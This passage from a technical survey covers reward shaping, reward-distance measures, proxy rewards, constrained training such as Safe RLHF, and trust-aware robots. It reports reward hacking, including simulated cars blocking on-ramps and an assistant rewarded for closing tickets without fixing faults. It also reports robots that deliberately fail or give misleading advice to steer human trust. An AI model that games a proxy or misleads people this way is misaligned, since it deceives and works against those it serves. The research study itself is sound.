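With an entropy bonus, the best policy is always at least slightly random, so the argument about gaps between deterministic policies doesn't apply. Skalse and colleagues describe this policy as a softmax over action values that include future entropy, where 1/α sets how strongly the policy favours higher-value actions.

For the assistant with α = 1 and a single state, the best policy soothes with probability 35% at each step. Its task return is about 9.49, which is 0.51 below the maximum. The ceiling on this loss is 6.9, because it is calculated as if the assistant collected entropy forever, but fixing the fault ends the episode. Using the trained policy's measured entropy return instead lowers the ceiling to 0.95. At α = 0.1, the assistant soothes about once in 22,000 steps and loses almost no task return.

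Lidayan and colleagues tested a much heavier bonus on an agent with 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10 per pull. The bonus was ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls. The agent kept switching between the right lever and others, and got less task reward than it would have by pulling the right one every time. Even more switching would give a higher combined reward. Cycling through ten different levers, including the right one, gives a bonus of about 23 per step (with natural logarithms) and an average task reward of 1, while always pulling the right lever gives a task reward of 10 and no bonus.

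### Bounds for two particular bonuses

Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, derived a bound on the size of a bonus that steers an agent towards its own best past behaviour. Their method records how often each action occurs in the agent's ten highest-scoring stored episodes, and rewards actions more common there than in its recent play. Before any limit on its size, the average bonus is exactly the negative KL divergence of the agent's recent action frequencies from those of its best episodes, so it is a drift penalty with those episodes as its reference.

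A squashing function then keeps the bonus within ±2κm per step, where κ is a scale the designer sets and m is the average size of the task reward. With constant shaping and a fixed m, the loss is at most 4κm/(1 − γ), which is the general formula with b = 2κm. If rewards are positive and average m per step, the agent's return is about m/(1 − γ), so with κ = 0.1 the loss could be up to 40% of the return.

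The method also fades the bonus to zero, but fading doesn't undo earlier updates. To predict whether the bonus helps, Pham and colleagues check whether the actions it favours are better than the policy's average. After they excluded one game, this check correctly predicted whether the bonus helped or hurt in all seven Atari games where it had a meaningful effect.

If the added term is potential-based, the loss in task performance has a bound that doesn't grow with the horizon. Lidayan and colleagues considered a learning algorithm that maximises its shaped return over only the next k steps. The shaping rewards telescope to $\gamma^k\phi(h_k)$ plus a constant. If |φ| never exceeds $\phi_{\max}$, this sum differs between two algorithms by at most $2\gamma^k\phi_{\max}$, so the algorithm can lose at most that much over those k steps.

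At γ = 0.99 and $\phi_{\max}$ = 1, the bound is 0.73 for k = 100 and 0.013 for k = 500. Over the whole future, Lidayan and colleagues' bound is

$$2\gamma^k\left(\phi_{\max} + R_{\max}\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest size of the task reward. If $R_{\max}$ is also 1, this comes to 1.3 for k = 500. The potential accounts for only 1% of it, and the rest is the cost of ignoring everything after step k.

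### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A designer may have two complete rewards to compare, one of which might be a reward model, rather than a known term to add. Subtracting one reward from the other is misleading, because doubling a reward changes its values without changing how it ranks policies. Researchers have therefore built distance measures that first remove differences that don't affect the ranking.

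Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It puts each reward into a standard form that strips out any potential-based shaping, then computes the correlation ρ between the two over a chosen collection of transitions. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 to 1. For finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, the loss from following the optimal policy for the wrong reward is at most

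$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

Here $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the size of the true reward, and K measures coverage. At every time step, neither optimal policy may make a transition more than K times as often as it appears in the collection. A collection that weights all transitions equally meets this condition with K no larger than the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 for 100 states and 4 actions. With that K, γ = 0.99 and a true reward of size 1, the ceiling for two rewards only 0.01 apart would be 640,000.

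EPIC is more useful for ranking rewards and for anticipating a change of environment. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B to C and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and looks perfectly trained until A becomes unreachable, and then it goes to C, the user's last choice. EPIC can detect the difference between the two rewards beforehand because it ignores which transitions are possible. For the same reason, it can't show that a loss must occur. For example, no choice of reward can do harm if the next state is random whatever the agent does.

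Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, took the environment's transitions into account and got bounds in both directions. Their standard form also removes differences in how a reward spreads over an action's possible next states, if the average stays the same. It then divides each reward by its size and measures the distance d between the results. Suppose that the second reward ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$. Under the first reward, switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ then loses at most

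$$U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d$$

where U is a constant for the environment and the chosen version of the distance. There is also some pair of policies for which the loss is at least a smaller constant times the same quantity. A small distance is thus both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. The theorem covers every pair of policies, not only optimal ones, so it still applies when training stops early. EPIC has no such guarantee relative to the range of returns, because a reward can be large in size while all policies earn nearly the same from it.

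*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a version of the distance between rewards scaled so that 0 means they rank policies the same way and 1 means they rank them in the opposite order. The distance between the assistant's training reward and its task reward is 0 for every bonus below 1 and jumps to 1 for every bonus above that. The magnitude bound doesn't show this jump, because it rises steadily as the bonus passes 1.

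In randomly generated problems with 32 states and 4 actions, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation with the actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the matching STARC distance. The distance is harder to estimate in larger problems. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between rewards that differed only by potential-based shaping was about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance was 0. The estimates still put the arm's five rewards in the expected order.

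### When the designer can't measure the true reward

The bounds on an added term assume that R measures performance on the task, but designers often train on a proxy, a stand-in for a true reward that nobody can write down. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a proxy good if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that some ordinary base policy encounters. In one of their examples, a traffic simulation, average speed is the proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated when human drivers behave as usual. Autonomous cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept the motorway flowing freely but left the cars on the ramps unable to finish their commutes.

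Their bound compares the trained policy with the base policy instead of the best one. Let r be the correlation, $G_{\text{proxy}}$ and $G_{\text{true}}$ the gains over the base policy in average discounted reward per step, each in standard deviations of its own reward under the base policy, and χ² a measure of how far the policy's visits to states and actions have moved. Then

$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

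A policy that does only half of what the base policy does, twice as often, has χ² = 1. One that does only a fifth, five times as often, has χ² = 4. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5 in the first case. In the second, the lower bound is −0.25, so improvement is not guaranteed. The theorem also does not cover situations that the base policy never encounters.

This framework also covers auxiliary terms. If λF is uncorrelated with R under the base policy and its standard deviation is three quarters of R's, then R + λF has a correlation of 0.8 with R.

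The bound suggests a penalty of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where σ is the proxy's standard deviation. The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions, and Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty of that kind can give such a guarantee. In a simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changed the action probabilities but moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two measures of drift are the same. The table gives median true rewards over five runs; higher is better.

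| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | – |

These results are for the best penalty weight, and finding that weight requires the true reward, which a designer in this position lacks. The formula for the weight also requires a value for r, which the designer would have to obtain. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework and makes the same assumption about r.

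Stopping training early can also limit the loss in task performance. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) treat each reward as a direction in the space of visit counts and assume that the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. Training first moves the visit counts roughly in the proxy's direction. When they reach the edge of what any policy can achieve, they have to turn and move along it, which may reduce the true reward.

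One stopping rule ends training when the proxy return gained per unit of change in visit counts falls below sin θ times the size of the proxy reward. For θ = 30°, training stops once the proxy return is rising at less than half the maximum possible rate. Until then, the return does not fall under any true reward within angle θ of the proxy. If both rewards have size 1, the loss compared with the best policy is at most D − d cos θ, where D is the width of the space of visit counts and d is the distance training has covered. Stopping sooner therefore weakens this bound.

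In tests on small simulated problems, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as any possible true reward would decrease. If the designer assumes too small an angle, the protection can fail completely. A designer who can measure the task return doesn't need the rule and can keep the version of the agent with the highest return.

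### A wrong task reward and unfinished training

A ceiling on the loss of R is useful only to the extent that R measures task performance. Suppose the assistant earns its reward of 10 for closing the support ticket, whether or not the fault is fixed. An added term that is guaranteed not to reduce R then preserves a policy that closes tickets without fixing the faults.

If R differs from the true reward by at most e at any step, the error acts like one more auxiliary term and adds up to 2e/(1 − γ) to the ceiling on lost task performance. But Laidlaw and colleagues found that realistic proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, so there may be no useful e. Their correlation measure and Karwowski and colleagues' angle measure require weaker assumptions than a limit on the error at every step, but a designer who can't observe the true reward can't fully check those assumptions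 either.

The ceiling on lost task performance includes the shortfall δ from imperfect optimisation, and nobody knows how large δ is for a large neural network. A low task score doesn't reveal it, because the added term and imperfect optimisation can both lower the score. Gleave and colleagues raise the same objection to judging a reward by the agent it produces.

An agent trained on R alone may also fall short of the optimum. If it would have ended 10 below, and an agent trained with the added term ends at most 5 below, including δ, then adding the term improves performance on R by at least 5.

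## How can a designer enforce a limit on the cost?

A designer who picks a weight for an added term learns its cost only after training, and may then have to pick another weight and train again. The alternative is to state the acceptable loss first. The designer sets a loss budget ε, the largest drop in task return worth accepting, and asks for as much auxiliary return as the budget allows:

$$\max_\pi\; J_F(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_R(\pi)\ \ge\ J_R(\pi^*)-\varepsilon$$

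This is a constrained Markov decision process, in which one reward sets the objective and the others restrict what policies can do, as the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains. The budget is in units of task return, so the designer doesn't need to know the scale of F. Doubling F doesn't change the solution, though it would double the effect of a fixed weight.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

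Suppose a calm user has a potential of 1 and an upset user has a potential of 0. The designer leaves the final potential in place because the user should be calm at the end. The added term then gives 0.81 to an assistant that soothes the user once before fixing the fault.

| Policy | Task return | Auxiliary return |
|---|---|---|
| Fix at once | 10 | 0 |
| Soothe once, then fix | 9 | 0.81 |
| Soothe twice, then fix | 8.1 | 0.73 |

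With a budget of 0.5, the task return must be at least 9.5. Fixing at once is the only policy in the table that qualifies, and it uses none of the budget. But an assistant that soothes first in half of cases has a task return of 9.5 and an auxiliary return of 0.405. It uses the whole budget, and no other policy within the budget has a higher auxiliary return.

No fixed weight selects this policy. Under R + λF, fixing at once is worth 10 and soothing first is worth 9 + 0.81λ, so the assistant never soothes when λ is below about 1.23 and always soothes above it. At the threshold, every mixture of the two policies scores the same, so the reward does not favour one half over any other proportion.

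The same thing happens in larger problems. For any fixed weight, some deterministic policy is optimal, but the best policy within a budget is usually a mixture of two deterministic policies. With a single limit, the agent needs to randomise in at most one state. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) places constrained problems in a wider class of goals and shows that a fixed reward on states and actions can't express that class.

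Randomising means two users with the same fault get different treatment. If the designer won't accept that, the assistant has to fix every fault at once, and the budget has no benefit.

### The Lagrangian method

In a small problem with known dynamics, a designer can compute the best constrained policy directly. For a learning agent, the usual approach is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a weight that training adjusts. Write b for the lowest acceptable task return, here 9.5, and μ for a multiplier that is never negative:

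$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\mu) = J_F(\pi) + \mu\,\big(J_R(\pi) - b\big)$$

The method first holds μ fixed and trains the policy on F + μR. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, and it ranks policies in the same way as R + λF with λ = 1/μ. The method then measures the policy's task return and updates the multiplier with a step size η:

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \mu + \eta\,(b - J_R(\pi))\big)$$

If the task return is below the limit, μ rises and the task counts for more in the next round. If the task return is above the limit, μ falls and the agent can pursue more auxiliary reward. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same rule, with one multiplier per limit, to a training algorithm that is now common for language models.

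Soothing first adds 0.81 units of auxiliary return and reduces task return by 1 unit, so the assistant soothes first whenever μ is below 0.81. The table starts from μ = 0.5 with η = 0.2.

| Round | μ | Best policy | Task return | Change in μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Soothe once, then fix | 9 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | Soothe once, then fix | 9 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | Soothe once, then fix | 9 | +0.1 |
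| 4 | 0.8 | Soothe once, then fix | 9 | +0.1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | Fix at once | 10 | −0.1 |
| 6 | 0.8 | Soothe once, then fix | 9 | +0.1 |

From round 4 onwards, the multiplier alternates between 0.8 and 0.9, and the policy alternates with it. Averaged over these rounds, the assistant soothes first 50% of the time, which is the right answer, but no single round produces that policy. A smaller step size narrows the swings in μ, but the policy still jumps. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) names this as a weakness of the method, since its guarantee covers the average over training and not the final policy. A designer could save the policies from several rounds and pick one at random for each user, but most designers want to release one model.

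The value around which μ settles is the rate at which auxiliary return rises with the budget. Here it is 0.81, so each extra 0.1 of budget adds 0.081 of auxiliary return. Multiplying the corresponding weight, 1/0.81, by the 0.405 of auxiliary return gained gives 0.5, so the previous section's ceiling on the loss equals the budget.

Several researchers have tried to stop the oscillation. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel borrowed a method from control engineering and made the multiplier depend on the current violation and its rate of change as well as on past violations. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies the updates for language-model training and claims to prove that the last policy converges, not only the average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty in place of a moving multiplier. A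 fixed penalty can select a mixture if it applies only to the shortfall. If the designer subtracts M × max(0, 9.5 − J_R) from the assistant's auxiliary return, with any M above 0.81, the single best policy is to soothe first half the time. The designer still has to know that M is large enough.

### When the best task return is unknown

The limit b depends on the best possible task return, which designers rarely know. They can estimate it by training an agent on the task reward alone. If that agent reaches only 8 in the assistant's problem, a budget of 0.5 sets the limit at 7.5, and the assistant may end up 2.5 below the true optimum of 10. If the designers guess 12, the limit is 11.5 and no policy can meet it. The multiplier then keeps rising until the assistant maximises the task return and ignores the added term.

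*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) makes the estimate part of training. Its method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), maximises the task reward plus a curiosity bonus, on condition that the agent earns as much task reward as the best policy for the task alone, so the loss budget is zero. Taken literally, this means the bonus can affect the final policy only when several policies are equally good at the task. The bonus is useful earlier in training, when the agent still has to find the task reward.

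EIPO trains two policies. The first maximises task reward only, and its return is the estimate of the optimum. The second maximises (1 + α)R + F, where R is the task reward, F is the added term and α is the multiplier. When the second policy earns less task reward than the first, α rises, and when it earns more, α falls. To reduce the experience it has to collect, EIPO estimates how well one policy would do from runs of the other, which works only if the two behave similarly. It trains them in alternating phases and switches when progress stops, because switching at every iteration gave worse results.

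Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO on a small map. A location at the top gave a reward of 1 per step, while a corridor at the bottom stayed novel because it contained dots that changed position every episode. An agent with an ordinary RND bonus did worse than one with no bonus, and EIPO did better than both over five runs. The multiplier fell for about the first half million frames, while the agent explored, and rose after about a million, once the agent had found the task reward.

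The main experiment covered 61 Atari games with at least five runs per method. Chen and colleagues measured the "probability of improvement", roughly the chance that a run of one method outscores a run of another on the same game. EIPO scored 0.65 against an agent trained on the task reward alone, with a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.67, while the plain RND bonus scored 0.49 against the same agent. EIPO scored 0.59 against a bonus that changed on a fixed schedule. A method that kept two similar policies but dropped the condition on task return did no better than RND with normalised task rewards, which suggests that the condition produced much of the gain.

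A figure of 0.65 is far from a guarantee for any particular game. On the games where curiosity helps most, EIPO's average normalised score was 436, against 427 for RND with normalised task rewards, but the difference means little because both intervals ran from about 100 to more than 850. Gains were also less consistent with another curiosity bonus. The condition compares the agent with a second policy that is still learning, so if both keep scoring zero on a hard game, the agent satisfies the limit while earning none of the available reward.

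*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) introduces Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO), a successor to EIPO with a different standard of comparison. HEPO requires the agent to earn at least as much task reward as a policy trained only on the designer's added term. Both policies learn from shared data, without EIPO's complicated switching rule. But this requirement can be much weaker than EIPO's. For example, a policy trained only on a bonus for each soothing step soothes forever and has a task return of zero, so every assistant meets the requirement. HEPO suits a designer whose added term already produces decent behaviour and who wants to improve on it, but it doesn't limit how far the task return can fall below its optimum.

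### Ranking objectives and allowing some slack

Some designers know which objective matters more but can't quantify the trade-off. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, developed a method for planning with ranked objectives and tested it on a semi-autonomous driving problem. In a lexicographic ranking, the second objective matters only between policies that tie on the first. Wray and colleagues point out that a strict ranking can be too rigid, because it rules out taking a minimal risk for a large saving. They therefore give objectives a slack, an amount of value that the agent may give up to improve lower-ranked ones. The order can also depend on the state.

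Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to agents that learn from experience. In one family of their algorithms, the agent keeps a separate value estimate for each reward. In each state it discards every action whose value on the first reward is more than a tolerance τ below the best, and then picks the remaining action with the highest value on the second reward. If τ is smaller than every gap between action values, the agent converges to the exact lexicographic optimum, but designers don't know those gaps in advance. For any τ, the loss on the first reward is eventually at most

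$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

because the agent can give up τ at every step. A designer with a total budget of ε should therefore set τ to (1 − γ)ε.

For the assistant, a budget of 0.5 gives τ = 0.05. Soothing has a task value 1 below that of fixing, so the assistant never soothes and uses none of the budget. If the designer raises τ to 1, soothing becomes acceptable whether the user is upset or calm. If the assistant also gets a bonus for each soothing step and judges actions by their best possible continuation, it soothes forever and loses 10, the most that the formula allows. This happens because at each step it assumes that the fix will come next, which makes soothing look only slightly worse than fixing. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes such failures to reach the goal, both when the slack is a fixed amount and when it is a proportion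 of the value.

In their main comparison, Skalse and colleagues ranked safety first and performance second in three simulated tasks, with ten runs per algorithm, and compared their algorithms with three existing methods for constrained training. The results varied by task:

| Task | Result for the lexicographic algorithms |
|---|---|
| Balancing a pole without leaving a safe area | All were quite safe, and one earned about as much reward as agents with no safety objective |
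| Crossing a grid with unsafe squares | Two earned the most reward at a level of safety similar to that of their main rivals, and the safest one earned none |
| Driving through a busy intersection | All had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but they learned to earn more reward |

Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms "fail gracefully" in the intersection, since they move on to the second objective when the first is too hard. For a real car this would be a poor outcome, because the designer put safety first and got a car that reaches its destination more often but crashes about as much as before. With an explicit limit on collisions, the designer could at least have seen that the agent was violating it. But setting a limit requires knowing what level of safety is achievable, which isn't necessary for ranking the objectives. Neither approach, in this form, keeps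 an agent safe while it is still learning.

### Limits in language-model training

In language-model training, designers often place the limit on harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model to score how helpful a response is and a separate cost model to score how harmful it is. Human annotators ranked the responses separately on each quality, and marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The cost model gives harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. Training aims to make responses as helpful as possible while keeping the average cost below a limit, using a multiplier on the cost that rises when the average exceeds that limit.

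Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, in three rounds. Annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's responses. In human comparisons, the final model also rated 364 points higher for helpfulness on the Elo scale used in chess, a gap that corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons. But each round included new human judgements, and the last two added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers, so the overall improvement can't be attributed to the multiplier alone.

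In a smaller experiment, Dai and colleagues trained models on helpfulness minus a fixed weight times cost, with weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, the two lowest weights favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but adjusting the weight during training still worked better. This may partly be because of the gaps between the weights tested, since in theory the policy that is best under the limit is also among the best for some fixed weight, as it was for the assistant at 1.23. Another possible reason, from Moskovitz and colleagues, is that training with the ideal weight fixed from the start isn't guaranteed to reach that policy.

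Moskovitz and colleagues used limits for a different purpose: to let each reward rise only as far as it remained a useful guide. They did this because training too hard on an imperfect reward model can lower true quality, a problem studied by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations, using one reward for similarity to a human reply and another for matching its intent. As a stand-in for true quality, they averaged several other automatic measures of the text. When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell. They called the turning point the proxy point, and found that it moved when they considered the two rewards together, because the rewards are correlated.

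Their best method kept the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while holding each reward at its proxy point. Its multipliers can be negative, so they can push a reward down as well as up. After ten preliminary runs to tune each approach, it scored higher over five runs than training with fixed weights. It was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the limits 10% higher or lower gave worse results. A version that maximised the rewards and capped each at its proxy point did less well, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

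Moskovitz and colleagues made several adjustments to get the multipliers to work. They kept the multipliers within a fixed range because noisy measurements made them unstable. They also made the updates depend less on past updates, since the multipliers otherwise stayed high long after the model had met its limits. Early in training, the model's value estimates were too inaccurate to show whether it was meeting a limit, so the researchers used the rewards it had collected instead.

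The method also requires some way to measure true quality to find the limits. A version that searched for them during a single training run saved computation but still needed to measure true quality along the way, and the researchers tried it on only two rewards. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) had the same problem when it tried the method with a language model as the reward model. Finding the proxy point required first training without a drift penalty and plotting the results against a separate "gold" model.

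Researchers have since applied these limits to other kinds of model and at other stages, including after training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) covers models that take images as well as text, and reports the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods it compared on five benchmarks. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off as it generates a response. The same paper describes SafeDPO, a 2025 method that replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training on preference data.

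### Limits on averages and on measurements

A limit on the average cost doesn't control how that cost is spread across users. If the assistant serves 1,000 users, it can meet a budget of 0.5 by soothing 500 of them once before fixing their faults, at a cost of 1 each, or by soothing 50 of them forever, at a cost of 10 each, and fixing everyone else's fault immediately. It prefers the first option if the added term is the terminal potential, but has no preference if the term is a bonus for each soothing step, because both options then give the same auxiliary return.

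Dai and colleagues wanted every response to satisfy the safety limit, but reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead. An average cost of zero allows one response in ten to score +9 if the other nine each score −1. Dai and colleagues can tighten the limit to make harmful responses rarer, but it still applies only to the average.

Two successors change this part of the method. HC-RLHF (2025) requires high confidence that the trained model is safe, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. Stricter conditions can leave the added term with little effect. If the designer limits the loss to 0.5 for every user, the assistant can't soothe anyone, because soothing once causes a loss of 1.

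A limit also applies only to what the designer measures. In the three rounds of *Safe RLHF*, the cost model correctly classified 95.6%, 84.5% and 85.9% of test responses as safe or harmful. A cost model that misclassifies about one response in seven can score a model as within its limit when it isn't, and training favours helpful responses whose harm the cost model has missed. The final figure of 2.45% is more reliable than the cost model's scores because it came from human annotators, though it covers only single-turn conversations. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the finished system with human judgements held back from training, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

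## How can a robot be rewarded for human trust at a bounded cost?

A robot's task return often depends on the people it works with, because they can ignore its advice or take over from it. They do this less when they trust the robot, so a designer may want to add a reward for trust. The designer then needs to limit how much that added reward reduces the task return.

Much of this research uses the definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which is the attitude that an agent "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Lee and See describe how reliance can go wrong through misuse, which is relying on automation inappropriately, or disuse, which is rejecting what it can do. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and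 the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

Whether trust helps the task depends on how accurate the robot is. Suppose a person judges correctly 60% of the time and follows the robot's advice with probability t. If the robot is right 90% of the time, the pair is right with probability 0.6 + 0.3t, so more trust helps. If the robot is right only 40% of the time, that probability is 0.6 − 0.2t, so more trust hurts.

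To plan around trust, a robot needs a model of how trust changes with experience (trust dynamics) and a model of how people behave at a given level of trust.

### Planning around a partner's trust

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, left the task reward unchanged and made trust a hidden part of the state, which the robot has to infer from the person's actions. The task was to clear three plastic bottles, a fish can and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in and move the object themselves.

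| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

The trust model was fitted to data from 222 people, who watched videos of the robot online and rated their trust after each step. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, with larger drops when trust had been high. People with more trust stepped in less often, especially for the glass.

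Chen and colleagues then compared two robots that never failed. One ignored trust and took the most valuable object first. The other used the trust model, so it started with the bottles and left the glass until last. Among 201 online participants, those working with the second robot stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In a study with a real robot and 20 participants, those working with the second robot never stepped in for the can and stepped in 71% less often for the glass. The team's reward was significantly higher in both studies. Average trust did not differ significantly, so the benefit seems to have come from reaching for the glass after trust had built up.

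Task reward and trust conflicted when Chen and colleagues made the robot less reliable. They assumed that it would fail with the glass 90% of the time, cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3, and allowed the robot to fail on purpose. Letting the robot try the glass has an expected reward of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, so the person should step in. Under the policy with the highest task return, the robot reached for the can first to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person didn't step in, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles to make the person more likely to step in for the glass. Failing with all three bottles gives up at most 0.9, which is worthwhile if it raises the chance of an intervention by at least about 12 percentage points.

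A policy that maximised trust instead of task reward started with the glass, because trust was lowest at the beginning and a failure then would damage it least. Over 10,000 runs, it averaged −1.65 in task reward, compared with −1.36 for the policy that maximised task reward. The task-maximising policy lowered trust, but the robot didn't deserve that trust, since it would probably have broken the glass. Chen and colleagues tested this only in simulation, with partners modelled on the online participants.

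### When misleading advice pays

A robot can also have a reason to lower trust that it does deserve. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. At each site, the robot scans for danger and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear, which takes time. Adding up the costs in health and time with the paper's weights gives these totals:

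| | Gear | No gear |
|---|---|---|
| Threat present | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

Wearing the gear is the better choice when the probability of a threat is above about 47%.

In the simulation, the person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust, which ranges from 0 to 1. Guo and colleagues compared two models of what the person does otherwise. In the disuse model, the person ignores the robot and relies on their own judgement. In the reverse-psychology model, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

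Under reverse psychology, a person with a trust of 0.2 does the opposite of what the robot recommends 80% of the time. If the person should go without gear, recommending gear gets them to do so 80% of the time, while honest advice works only 20% of the time. The misleading recommendation usually turns out to be wrong, which lowers trust further and makes the next one more effective. Very low trust is therefore about as useful to the robot as very high trust. Since failures change trust more than successes do, the robot misled even some people whose trust was slightly above one half.

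The robot never misled anyone when it assumed the disuse model, because advice cannot influence a person who ignores it. The misleading advice therefore depends on an assumption about people. Guo and colleagues cite evidence of reverse psychology between humans but did not test whether people respond to robots this way.

To discourage misleading advice, they added a bonus for each recommendation that turned out to be right. The bonus was about 30 at the first site and fell to about 0.04 at the last. The table shows average results over 10,000 runs for an accurate robot and a person whose trust starts at one third.

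| What the robot assumes and is rewarded for | Mission reward if people do the opposite | Mission reward if people use their own judgement | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology, task only | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| Reverse psychology, task and trust bonus | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Disuse, task only | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

If distrustful people really do the opposite, the bonus lowers the mission reward by 65. If they use their own judgement, it raises the mission reward by 46, because it partly corrects the robot's wrong assumption. A robot with the right assumption does even better without any bonus. When trust starts at two thirds instead, the bonus hardly lowers the mission reward. But Guo and colleagues chose the size of the bonus by hand and had no guarantee of how much mission reward would be lost.

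### A guarantee for a mission of fixed length

In *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) set out to build a trust reward with a known maximum cost. They model the interaction as a two-player Markov game that lasts N rounds. In each round, the robot acts, the person sees the action and responds, and the state changes. The person's way of responding is fixed, so the robot faces an ordinary Markov decision process.

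The state includes the person's trust, which follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions over the range from 0 to 1. Its two parameters, α and β, represent the person's accumulated good and bad experiences with the robot, and expected trust is α/(α + β). After round n, the parameters become

$$\alpha_{n+1} = \alpha_n + w^s p_n, \qquad \beta_{n+1} = \beta_n + w^f(1-p_n)$$

Here $p_n$ is the robot's performance, which in the gear example is 1 for a correct recommendation and 0 for a wrong one. The constants $w^s$ and $w^f$ set how much a success and a failure count.

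Guo and Yang introduced this model in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020). It reflects three findings about trust: it changes gradually from its previous level, failures affect it more than successes, and it stabilizes with experience. For example, let $w^s = 1$ and $w^f = 2$. If α and β are both 2, expected trust starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.6 after a success or 0.33 after a failure. If both are 50, it moves only to 0.505 or 0.49.

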